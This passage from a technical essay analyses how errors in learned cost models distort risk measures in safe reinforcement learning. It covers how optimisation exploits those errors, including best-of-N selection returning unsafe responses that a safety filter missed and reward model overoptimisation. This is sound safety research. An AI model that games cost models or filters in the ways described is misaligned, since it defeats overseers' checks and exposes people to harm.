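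Xue and colleagues then used a learned model of the robot's movements to find states that lead to flagged ones. They tested this on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with an existing algorithm that learns from recordings. The algorithm met the safety limit in 15 tasks with the generated cost and in none without it. Its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, partly because the cost includes many false alarms by design. The comparison favours the new method, since the original algorithm had neither the written rule nor the 100 unsafe examples. Safety was worse when the researchers skipped the checks, did not ask for extra strictness, or used DeepSeek R1 as the language model instead of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

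Like AutoCost's search, these checks can't reveal a hazard that nobody listed, so the people who write the rule still have to decide what counts as harm.

*LCO* (2026) gives the language model part of that job too. For agents that carry out tasks on a computer, it prompts a language model to list what could go wrong and propose safety constraints, and it also uses a model to compare the safety of pairs of trajectories. Given a description of the warehouse, a capable model might well include the fire exit in its list. But designers who trained a cost on the model's comparisons would still need another way to set the level of the cost, as they do with human comparisons.

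## How much does an error in the cost change each risk measure?

Hand-written rules, labels, comparisons, demonstrations and pretrained models all produce a modelled cost $\hat C$ that differs from the true cost $C$. How much the difference matters depends on the risk measure that the budget limits. To isolate the effect, suppose that the policy stays fixed, so that $C$ and $\hat C$ describe the same trajectories. (The errors usually grow once the policy adapts to the cost model.)

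### When the modelled cost of a catastrophe is zero

The mean, chance constraints, VaR, CVaR and the worst case depend only on how often each total cost occurs. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) calls such measures distribution-based and notes that the vast majority of risk measures used in finance are of this kind.

Suppose the warehouse robot's detector never recognises crouching workers. One robot strikes a crouching worker in 0.2 per cent of shifts, and another never strikes anybody. $\hat C$ is zero in every shift for both robots, so every distribution-based measure has the same value for both. The values remain equal if we reduce $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 or switch to the worst case.

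The severity of the strike doesn't affect the measures of $\hat C$ either. If the true damage is a million instead of 100, the true mean is 10,000 times higher, but every measure of $\hat C$ is still zero. Bounding the error therefore requires information from outside $\hat C$ about how often the cost model is wrong, or by how much.

### The mean and CVaR

For the mean, the average size of the error is enough. Call it $\Delta$:

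$$\big|\mathbb{E}[C]-\mathbb{E}[\hat C]\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|C-\hat C| \;=\; \Delta.$$

The true mean equals the modelled mean, plus the cost the model misses, minus the cost it adds by mistake. If the model only misses cost, the modelled mean is too low by exactly $\Delta$. For the warehouse robot, a detector that misses a random half of the strikes has $\Delta = 0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$, so the modelled mean is 0.1 instead of the true 0.2.

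Some papers instead start from the largest error in a single step. *FR-LUX* (2025), which trains policies for trading, shows that if the cost of every step is right to within $\delta$, the discounted total is right to within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $100\,\delta$, which is useful when the error is small at every step, as with a meter that always reads slightly low. For a missed strike, $\delta$ is 100, so the bound is 10,000, far more than the actual shift of 0.1.

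The bound for CVaR follows from its minimisation formula, in which CVaR is the smallest value of $\nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[(C-\nu)_+]$ over all $\nu$. Pick any value of $\nu$ and replace $C$ with $\hat C$. In each episode, $(C-\nu)_+$ changes by at most $|C-\hat C|$, so its average changes by at most $\Delta$ and the whole expression by at most $\Delta/\alpha$. Since this holds for every $\nu$, the two minimum values also differ by at most $\Delta/\alpha$:

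$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat C)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{\alpha}.$$

In *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, Prashanth and Bhat (2022) prove a slightly stronger version that replaces $\Delta$ with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average error that any pairing of true and modelled episodes could produce. If the detector misses one strike and falsely reports another of the same size, the distance is zero because the two distributions are the same.

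For the robot, $\Delta/\alpha = 0.1/0.01 = 10$, and the error lowers CVaR by the full 10, from 20 to 10. A policy with a true CVaR of 20 therefore passes a CVaR budget of 10. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that no smaller bound holds in general. If we know only $\hat C$ and that its average error is $\Delta$, the true CVaR could be exactly $\Delta/\alpha$ higher than the CVaR of $\hat C$, because every cost in the tail could be too low by that amount.

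CVaR gives no extra protection against missed strikes here. When strikes are rarer than $\alpha$ and nothing else has a cost, CVaR is the mean divided by $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.01$ a CVaR budget of 10 is the same constraint as a mean budget of 0.1. Missed strikes leave CVaR unchanged only when the recorded strikes are still enough to make up the worst $\alpha$ of shifts. For example, if a robot strikes somebody in 4 per cent of shifts, missing half of the strikes leaves CVaR at 100, but a robot with that strike rate should not be in use.

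*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* bounds the error in CVaR by $\delta_q/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\delta_q$ is the root-mean-square error over all the quantiles of the cost distribution. For the robot with half its strikes missed, $\delta_q$ is about 3.2, so the bound is about 32, which is looser than the 10 given by $\Delta/\alpha$. The new bound is tighter when the error affects all shifts equally. For example, if every quantile is wrong by 1, it is 10, while $\Delta/\alpha$ is 100.

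The theorem concerns errors in a network that predicts costs. The algorithm keeps those errors out of the Lagrange multiplier by updating it from the recorded costs of recent episodes. This doesn't help when the cost function $\hat c$ is wrong, because the recorded costs also come from $\hat c$.

The paper also bounds the true CVaR under each kind of constraint. Meeting a budget $d$ on CVaR keeps the true CVaR below $d + \delta_q/\sqrt{\alpha}$, while meeting the same budget on the mean only keeps it below $(d+\delta_q)/\alpha$. Much of the CVaR constraint's advantage comes from using the same number for both budgets. For example, a budget of 10 on the mean cost would allow the robot to strike somebody in a tenth of its shifts.

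### Chance constraints and VaR

A chance constraint loosens by the probability of a miss. An episode whose true cost exceeds the limit $\eta$ either exceeds it under the model as well or doesn't, so

$$\mathbb{P}(C>\eta) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\hat C>\eta) + \mathbb{P}(C>\eta \text{ and } \hat C\le\eta).$$

The robot's strike probability of 0.002 per shift is the sum of the 0.001 that the cost function labels and the 0.001 that it misses. If the designers tolerate a strike in one shift in 1,000, the robot passes even though strikes occur at twice that rate. The missed probability isn't multiplied by $1/\alpha$, and the severity of the missed strike doesn't matter.

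However, a small average error is not enough to make a chance constraint accurate. With $\eta = 50$, a collision that costs 50.1 and that the model scores at 49.9 counts as a miss. A margin $t$ solves this. If $C$ is above $\eta$ while $\hat C$ is at most $\eta - t$, the error is larger than $t$, and errors that large occur in at most a fraction $\Delta/t$ of episodes. Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}(C>\eta) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\hat C>\eta-t) + \frac{\Delta}{t}.$$

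With $\eta = t = 50$ and half the robot's strikes missed, this gives $0.001 + 0.1/50 = 0.003$, which is above the true value of 0.002.

An error in the cost can make VaR jump. Suppose a worse robot strikes somebody in 1.2 per cent of shifts, and the detector misses a quarter of the strikes. Recorded strikes then fall to 0.9 per cent of shifts, which is below $\alpha = 0.01$, so VaR falls from 100 to 0. The mean falls only from 1.2 to 0.9, and CVaR from 100 to 90.

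A much better detector could cause the same jump. If the robot strikes somebody in 1.01 per cent of shifts and the detector misses one strike in fifty, the recorded rate is 0.99 per cent. The average error in the cost is only 0.02, but VaR falls from 100 to 0, while CVaR falls only from 100 to 99.

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the highest true VaR that is compatible with a given average error. A given average error raises VaR most when it lifts the lowest costs in the tail to a common level $v$, so the highest true VaR is the $v$ that uses up the whole error. Suppose the detector records strikes in 0.1 per cent of shifts, and the rest of the 1 per cent tail has a recorded cost of zero. The recorded VaR is then zero, but with an average error of 0.1 the true VaR could be as high as $0.1/0.009$, or about 11, if the model misses moderate harm in the remaining 0.9 per cent of shifts.

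If the recorded strikes instead make up 0.9 per cent of shifts, only another 0.1 per cent of shifts need their cost raised, and the same average error is enough to raise VaR to 100. If the strikes make up exactly 1 per cent, any error would be enough.

### The worst case and the entropic measure

The worst-case cost stays at 100 even if the detector misses 99 per cent of strikes, because each strike it detects still has a cost of 100. It falls to zero only if the detector misses every strike. In practice, however, the worst case has to be estimated from a log, and misses make it more likely that the log contains no recorded strike. The chance that a log of 1,000 shifts contains at least one is about 86 per cent with a perfect detector and 63 per cent with one that misses half of the strikes. A single false alarm raises the worst case to 100 for a robot that never touches anybody.

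The entropic risk measure is smoother than the worst case but also gives extra weight to high costs. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, define it for profits. For costs, it is

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big],$$

where a larger $\theta > 0$ means more caution. At $\theta = 0.1$ the robot's value is 38.1, and missing half of the strikes reduces it to 31.4. In general, randomly missing half of all harmful episodes lowers the measure by at most $\log(2)/\theta$, here 6.9, however severe they are.

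Errors in severity affect the entropic measure far more. The table compares the two kinds of error for the robot that strikes somebody once in 500 shifts.

| Measure | True cost | Half the strikes missed | Every strike scored as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a positive cost | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| VaR, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 20 | 10 | 2 |
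| Worst case | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Entropic, $\theta = 0.1$ | 38.1 | 31.4 | 0.03 |

Scoring strikes at a tenth of their true cost reduces the mean, CVaR and the worst case tenfold, but it reduces the entropic measure more than a thousandfold. The probability of a positive cost stays the same, so a chance constraint may be better when designers trust their detector but not the scale they use to score damage.

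The entropic error also has no bound in terms of $\Delta$ alone. Suppose the cost model assigns zero cost to an accident whose true cost is 1,000 and which happens once in 10,000 shifts, and nothing else has a cost. The average error is again 0.1 and the true CVaR is 10, but the true entropic value is about 908.

If no episode's cost is wrong by more than $M$, then $C \le \hat C + M$. Adding $M$ to every episode's cost adds $M$ to every measure in the table except the probability, so the true value of each of these measures is at most $M$ above the modelled one. This holds even for VaR, whose jumps come from rare large errors rather than small errors in every episode. But a missed strike makes $M$ 100, so the bound then allows the model to underestimate the measure by up to 100.

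*A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) lists other measures whose change is bounded in terms of the average error. Spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles, change by at most the largest weight times $\Delta$. CVaR is the special case with a weight of $1/\alpha$ throughout the tail.

The survey also gives a counterexample, a measure that assigns a value of $\sqrt{p}$ to a harm of size 1 with probability $p$. If the true probability is four in a million and the model's estimate is one in a million, the value falls from 0.002 to 0.001, a drop 333 times as large as the average error. The ratio is higher for rarer harms. Models of how people judge risk often give small probabilities extra weight in a similar way, so the example isn't artificial.

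### How false alarms loosen a budget

False alarms may seem harmless because they never lower a risk measure. They become dangerous when designers choose the budget by looking at the costs they currently measure. Let $p$ be the share of frames that are really catastrophic, $s$ the share of those that the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of safe frames that it flags. Then

$$\text{flagged share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

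For the earlier frame classifier, $s$ is 99 per cent, $f$ is 1 per cent and $p$ is one in 10,000, so the flagged share is 1.01 per cent. If the budget is set at that level, a policy that avoids the false flags can cause 102 times as many real catastrophes as before without exceeding it.

Improving the classifier can have a similar effect. If an update halves the false alarm rate and nobody lowers the budget, the constraint allows about 52 times as many catastrophes. Tidying the warehouse could do the same if coats on hooks cause most of the false alarms.

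The obvious remedy is to subtract the false alarms, which means solving the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}.$$

With the exact values, this recovers one in 10,000. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the designers believe that $f$ is 0.98 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the estimate of $p$ triples, and at 1.02 per cent it is negative. They would need to know the false alarm rate extremely precisely for the policy that is running.

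False alarms also change which episodes end up in the tail. In a shift of 1,000 frames, the classifier wrongly flags about ten on average. If these errors are independent, the worst 1 per cent of shifts all have at least 18 flags. A catastrophic frame adds only one flag, so most of the shifts that determine CVaR are ones in which the classifier made unusually many errors.

The problem is worse when one false alarm counts as a whole accident. Suppose coats on hooks cause false strikes in 2 per cent of shifts, each false strike costs 100, and no shift can cost more than 100. VaR and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ are both 100, whether the robot strikes somebody in every shift or never does. Every policy with that many false alarms therefore fails if the budget is below 100, and every policy passes if the budget is 100.

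### Is VaR more robust than CVaR?

The jumps in VaR seem to contradict a well-known result from finance. Cont and colleagues argue that VaR is more robust than CVaR when analysts compute them from past data. They took 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio, for which VaR and CVaR at the 1 per cent level were 8.9 and 9.3 million dollars. When they added one more loss and increased its size, CVaR kept rising, while the change in VaR levelled off.

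An estimate is robust if, for any large enough sample, a small change in the true distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. By this definition, CVaR and the mean are never robust. In the family of distribution-based measures studied, no robust measure always keeps the risk of a combined portfolio at or below the sum of its parts' risks. VaR is robust if the quantile is unique, but it loses this advantage if analysts first fit a normal distribution to the data, because the effect of an added loss then grows with the square of its size.

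As a compromise, they suggest averaging VaR over a range of tail fractions that leaves out the most extreme losses. That may suit a bank worried about bad data, but with catastrophe labels it could hide rare catastrophes. If the average covers tail fractions from 0.001 to 0.01, a robot that strikes somebody once in 1,000 shifts has a measured risk of zero.

Krätschmer and colleagues object to this definition of robustness. Two distributions can be close by the usual statistical standard and still have completely different tails, so a measure can be robust in this sense only if it largely ignores the tail. They propose instead a numerical index that runs from full sensitivity to the tail to robustness in the classical sense. This seems the better way to think about catastrophes, since a measure that hardly changes when a strike is missed would also hardly change when one is recorded.

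Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, reach the opposite conclusion from Cont and colleagues. They argue that comparing VaR and CVaR on the same portfolio is misleading, because investors choose different portfolios depending on which measure the regulator uses. They therefore find the position that minimises each measure under an assumed model, then check whether that position's risk stays close to the calculated value when the true model is slightly different.

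In the least restricted of the three investment problems studied, investors can push VaR down without limit, so there is no best position. In the other two, the best position for VaR combines a small loss most of the time with a large loss whose probability is just low enough for VaR to ignore it. A slight error in that probability ruins the result. Under fairly mild conditions, the best positions for CVaR don't have this problem, provided the model's errors are small on average. A rare but enormous error can still change CVaR a lot.

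The two results are compatible because, with catastrophe labels, optimisation can lead to the one point where Cont and colleagues' guarantee for VaR doesn't apply. Suppose training maximises reward under a VaR budget at $\alpha = 0.01$. Strikes in up to 1 per cent of shifts don't affect VaR, so if taking risks increases reward, training will push the policy towards that limit. At exactly 1 per cent, the quantile is no longer unique, because any value from 0 to 100 separates the worst 1 per cent of shifts from the rest.

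Embrechts and colleagues also tried minimising the highest VaR over a range of possible models. In the one example they could solve, this made VaR robust, but the best position still had a small chance of a large loss.

### Contaminated data and single observations

When costs have no fixed maximum, a few wrong labels can do more damage. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study losses with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. They assume only that the average of $C^{1+\lambda}$ is finite for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If two cost distributions never disagree by more than $q$ about the probability of any event, their CVaRs differ by at most

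$$\frac{K}{\alpha}\, q^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

where $K$ depends on $\lambda$ and on the limit on that average. A cost model that is wrong in a fraction $q$ of episodes satisfies this condition. For costs between 0 and 100, the error is at most $100\,q/\alpha$, so halving the share of wrong episodes halves the bound. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the exponent is one third, and halving the bound takes an eightfold reduction in wrong episodes. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that no better exponent is possible without stronger assumptions.

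They also propose an estimator for data in which a fraction of the observations are corrupted. It divides the data into blocks, caps extreme losses, estimates the risk in each block and takes the median of those estimates. More data reduces the sampling error, but not the part of the error bound that comes from the corruption. The method is also impractical for models with many parameters.

Medians also discard unusual blocks, which is a problem when catastrophes are rare. Most blocks of 100 shifts contain no strike by the warehouse robot, so the median block has a cost of zero. The blocks would have to be several times larger before a typical one contained a strike. This makes the estimator better suited to removing false alarms than to recovering missed catastrophes.

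CVaR estimates are easily distorted even without heavy tails, because they rely on so few episodes. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, a CVaR constraint effectively uses only a fraction $\alpha$ of the sample. For the robot's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$, only the worst ten of 1,000 logged shifts count, and each recorded strike adds $100/10 = 10$ to the estimate. One missing label can therefore lower the estimate by 10, which is the entire budget.

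A single wrong label can also change which policy looks safer. Suppose policy A has two strikes in 1,000 shifts, so its estimated CVaR is 20. Policy B has one strike and five hard bumps that cost 10 each, so its estimate is $(100 + 50)/10 = 15$, and the designers would choose B. If the detector misses one of A's strikes, A's estimate falls to 10 and they would choose A instead.

When losses are heavy-tailed, collecting more data reduces this risk only slowly. Mulumudi and colleagues construct two options, one with a lower CVaR, and show that adding or removing one observation can reverse which one is chosen. If the losses have a finite average $k$-th power only up to some $k$ between 1 and 2, the probability of drawing a sample of size $n$ in which this can happen shrinks no faster than about $n^{1-k}$, apart from logarithmic factors. At $k = 1.5$, a hundred times as much data would lower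 this bound only about tenfold. The construction uses artificial losses that can be arbitrarily large, so the result doesn't apply directly to a cost with a fixed maximum, but it does apply to the kind of harm that a cap of 100 might be hiding, such as a robot starting a fire.

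## What happens when a policy is optimised against a flawed cost model?

A cost model that is accurate on its training data can still allow far more harm than we would expect from that accuracy, because training changes the policy in response to the cost model. A policy can lower its modelled cost, $\hat C$, by becoming safer or by visiting states where the cost model underestimates the cost. Policies that hardly move are safer but give up reward. The Road Runner system instead learned to die in a corner of the screen, where the cost model was wrong. Training favours whichever way of lowering $\hat C$ keeps more reward.

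### When a constraint increases harm

Suppose the warehouse has a third route, through a restocking area where workers crouch and the detector never recognises them. The robot strikes somebody there in 1 per cent of shifts.

| Route | Reward | Modelled cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 110 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Restocking area | 105 | 0 | 1 |

The budget is 0.1, and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero with a step size of 100, as before. The robot begins on the fast route. After three rounds $\lambda$ reaches 30, and the fast route's score drops to $110 - 30 \times 0.2 = 104$. The restocking route now scores higher, so the robot switches to it. That route's recorded cost is zero, so $\lambda$ falls to 20 and the robot returns to the fast route. It then keeps alternating between the two. The modelled cost averages exactly 0.1, while the true cost averages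 0.6.

Without the constraint, the robot would have stayed on the fast route, at a true cost of 0.2. The constraint tripled that cost, because penalising recorded strikes made the route with unrecorded strikes more attractive. If the restocking route had earned only 96, training would never have led the robot to take it, and the same gap in the cost model would have done no harm.

In this example, setting the multiplier $\lambda$ from incident reports, which give the true cost, makes things worse. Once the robot is on the restocking route, $\lambda$ rises by 90 every round, but the route's modelled cost is zero, so no value of $\lambda$ affects its score. The robot stays there permanently, at a true cost of 1. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives a one-step problem in which the multiplier also grows without limit while the policy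 stays unsafe.

In a milder case, they trained teams of simulated agents inside a world model that also predicts cost, and compared its predictions with what happened in the real simulator. In a StarCraft battle where the cost was mainly the number of units lost, the cost predictor's average error on recorded data was less than 1 per cent of the real cost. Yet over the 14-step stretches used to train the policy, the model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall was about a third of the real cost, both in that battle and in a task with a speed limit. In the StarCraft battle, it probably came from the model's errors in predicting which states would come next. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of optimisation from ordinary prediction error, but it shows that a cost predictor can be accurate on recorded data and still underestimate cost during policy training.

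Shmueli and Shperberg set their multiplier from real costs, which seems to help when the cost model underestimates costs but doesn't miss them entirely. In the StarCraft battle, the average cost was 2.05, compared with 2.49 when the multiplier was set from predicted costs, and the win rate was the same. The difference in cost is within the spread of the three runs.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* points out that, during training, overestimating cost in dangerous regions can keep a policy out of them, while underestimating it can draw the policy in. So misses and false alarms that balance on the training data stop balancing as the policy changes.

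### How much of the accuracy carries over

A simple bound relates errors on the data to errors after training. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of steps in the data with state $s$ and action $a$, and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ the share under the new policy. Let $M$ be the set of missed catastrophes, and $\varepsilon$ the share of steps in the data that belong to it. For the new policy, that share is

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in M} \rho_\pi(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{(s,a)\in M} \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,\mu(s,a) \;\le\; \left(\max_{s,a} \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\right)\varepsilon.$$

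So the miss rate can grow by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio, across state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) calls this largest ratio single-policy concentrability. It is never below 1, and according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it approaches 1 when the data closely match the policy's behaviour.

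Suppose the data come from 1,000 shifts of 1,000 steps, and the cost model misses a catastrophe at ten of the million steps. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, or one missed step every 100 shifts. All ten are in one narrow aisle, where the robot spent 0.1 per cent of its time. After training, the robot uses the aisle as a shortcut and spends 20 per cent of its time there. If its behaviour inside the aisle is otherwise unchanged, the largest ratio is 200, and the bound on the miss rate is 0.002, or two missed steps per shift. The actual rate equals the bound because all the missed states are in the aisle.

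The bound is hard to use before training ends, because the ratio depends on the policy that training produces. The ratio is infinite if that policy can reach a state that never appears in the data. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) describes how it can also become very large when the data cover every action. Suppose the robot in the data turns left at each junction at least 10 per cent of the time, and every sequence of turns leads to a different place. After 100 junctions, a new policy that always turns right reaches a place that the robot in the data reaches with probability at most $0.9^{100}$, so the ratio there is at least 37,000.

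Designers could instead require a ratio that covers every possible policy. They would then need data from every state any policy might reach, and getting that data for catastrophic states means causing catastrophes or simulating them.

### Filtering responses and keeping the best

Optimisation can exploit a flawed cost model even without training. Many language-model systems draw several responses to a prompt, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the remaining response that a reward model scores highest. The filter is in effect a cost model with a budget of zero. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analysed this procedure in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They define safety hacking as the procedure returning an unsafe response that the filter wrongly accepted.

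For a single response, let $u$ be the probability that it is unsafe, passes the filter and gets a reward score above some level $t$. Let $v$ be the probability that it is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. For $N$ independent responses and any choice of $t$,

$$(1-v)^N - (1-v-u)^N \;\le\; P(\text{unsafe response returned}) \;\le\; 1-(1-u)^N+(1-u-v)^N.$$

The lower bound is the probability that at least one accepted unsafe response scores above $t$ and no accepted safe response does, in which case the procedure has to return an unsafe response. The upper bound comes from the reverse case, where a safe response scores above $t$ and no unsafe one does, so the procedure returns a safe response.

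Suppose 1 per cent of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe response. If $t$ is the highest safe score, $v$ is zero and the lower bound is $1 - 0.99^N$. Drawing more responses, which is meant to improve quality, therefore raises the probability of returning an unsafe one to at least 0.63 for $N = 100$ and 0.99 for $N = 500$.

The probability of an unsafe result approaches 1 as $N$ grows if $Nv$ goes to zero and $Nu$ goes to infinity for some level $t$, which may rise with $N$. Unsafe responses then increasingly outnumber safe ones at very high scores, though they don't have to beat every safe one. For example, this happens if the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a larger spread for the accepted unsafe responses than for the safe ones.

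High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible responses, one of which is unsafe and has probability $\varepsilon$. The filter gives the unsafe response a safety score exactly at its threshold $\tau$, when the correct score is zero, and the reward model overrates it by $\xi$. Both score the safe response correctly. Their root-mean-square errors are therefore $\tau\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\xi\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which approach zero as $\varepsilon$ does. But the procedure returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the $N$ draws, which has probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\tau$ is 0.95, the filter's error is about 0.001, yet 4.6 million draws give a 99 per cent chance of returning the unsafe response.

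A long reinforcement-learning run may well try millions of actions, which is more than the number of responses anyone draws for one prompt. The theorems don't cover such a run because they require independent draws from a fixed distribution. Wachi and colleagues suspect that methods which steer towards high scores amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but they haven't shown it.

### How large the effect is in practice

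In a toy simulation, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and accepted, 1 per cent were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors had five times the spread for the unsafe group. The share of unsafe results rose from about 2 per cent with one candidate to 99.96 per cent with 8,192. When the errors had the same spread in both groups, the share fell to zero by 32 candidates, because the safe candidates really were better.

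The effect was much smaller in the language-model experiments. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections designed to provoke harmful answers and drew 256 responses to each from a small Qwen model. The main filter was Llama Guard 3, and the main reward model was Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to determine which responses were really unsafe. The table shows the percentage of returned responses that were unsafe. The last two columns split the figure for 256 responses into cases with no accepted safe response and cases where an unsafe response outscored the safe ones.

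| Filter and reward model | 1 response | 256 responses | No safe response | Outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

The first two rows use the same responses, filter and safety labels, so the difference between 13.4 and 6.8 per cent comes entirely from the reward model. Someone who tested only the filter could not have predicted this difference. With Beaver, the answers' reward scores kept rising as the number of responses grew, but a language model that judged the answers for both safety and usefulness also rated them lower.

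Still, more than two thirds of the unsafe results with Beaver already appeared with a single response. For these systems, the filter's original misses matter more than the amplification. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of those misses may not be real.

### Limiting how far selection can go

One way to limit the amplification is to keep the final choice close to a random accepted response. Let $\pi_0$ be the distribution of accepted responses, $\kappa$ the share of them that are unsafe, and $\pi$ the distribution of the responses that the system returns. Wachi and colleagues measure concentration by

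$$C_\pi = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is 1 plus a standard distance between distributions, the chi-squared divergence. It is the average of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ over the returned responses, so it never exceeds the largest ratio. *Q* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) prefers this kind of average to the maximum for the same reason. The probability of an unsafe result then satisfies

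$$\big|P_\pi(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{(C_\pi-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)},$$

however many responses the system draws. If $\kappa$ is 1 per cent and $C_\pi$ is 2, the probability is at most about 11 per cent. If $C_\pi$ is 1, the system returns a random accepted response and the probability is exactly $\kappa$. Only a better filter can lower $\kappa$ itself.

Wachi and colleagues turn this into a selection method. It clips the reward scores to a fixed range and maximises the average clipped score minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(C_\pi-1)$, which keeps $C_\pi$ at or below $1 + \text{range}/\beta$. In the toy simulation with $\beta = 1$, the share of unsafe results stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent for every number of candidates. With $\beta = 0.02$, which allows much stronger selection, the share reached 15 per cent.

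The theoretical guarantee is far looser than these results. The range in the simulation was 4, so $C_\pi$ could be as high as 5, and with $\kappa$ at 2.5 per cent the bound is about 34 per cent. The proof also shows that no response becomes more than $1 + \text{range}/\beta$ times as likely as under $\pi_0$, so the visitation-ratio argument gives a tighter bound of $5 \times 2.5 = 12.5$ per cent.

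Limiting concentration on the highest-scoring responses also reduces the benefit of a good ranking. With the Skywork reward model, the limited method returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for taking the highest score. A designer would need to know which reward model ranks unsafe responses too high before deciding whether the limit helps.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

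Researchers first measured this kind of problem with rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that a language model trained against a learned reward model can exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so the usual objective penalises moving away from the original policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original, and averages this over the new policy's responses.

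Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against the small ones. As the KL divergence $K$ from the original model grew, the true reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves, with constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ that depended on the reward model:

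$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = \sqrt{K}\,\big(k_1 - k_2\sqrt{K}\big), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = \sqrt{K}\,\big(k_1 - k_2 \log\sqrt{K}\big).$$

For best-of-$n$ selection, $K$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000. The true reward peaks at $\sqrt{K} = k_1/(2k_2)$ and returns to its starting level when $\sqrt{K}$ is twice that value.

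In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the original model. It only made training stop closer to that model, much like early stopping, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

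*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

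$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The $\log M$ appears because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $2M$ responses is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. If the policy moves further from the original than $\log M$ justifies, it gains nothing and risks exploiting errors. Increasing the data from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 13.8, so a hundred times as much data justifies only 50 per cent more divergence. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and three sizes of reward model.

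### When the errors have heavy tails

A KL limit works only if very large errors are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the learned reward has a heavy tail, meaning the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average learned reward while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

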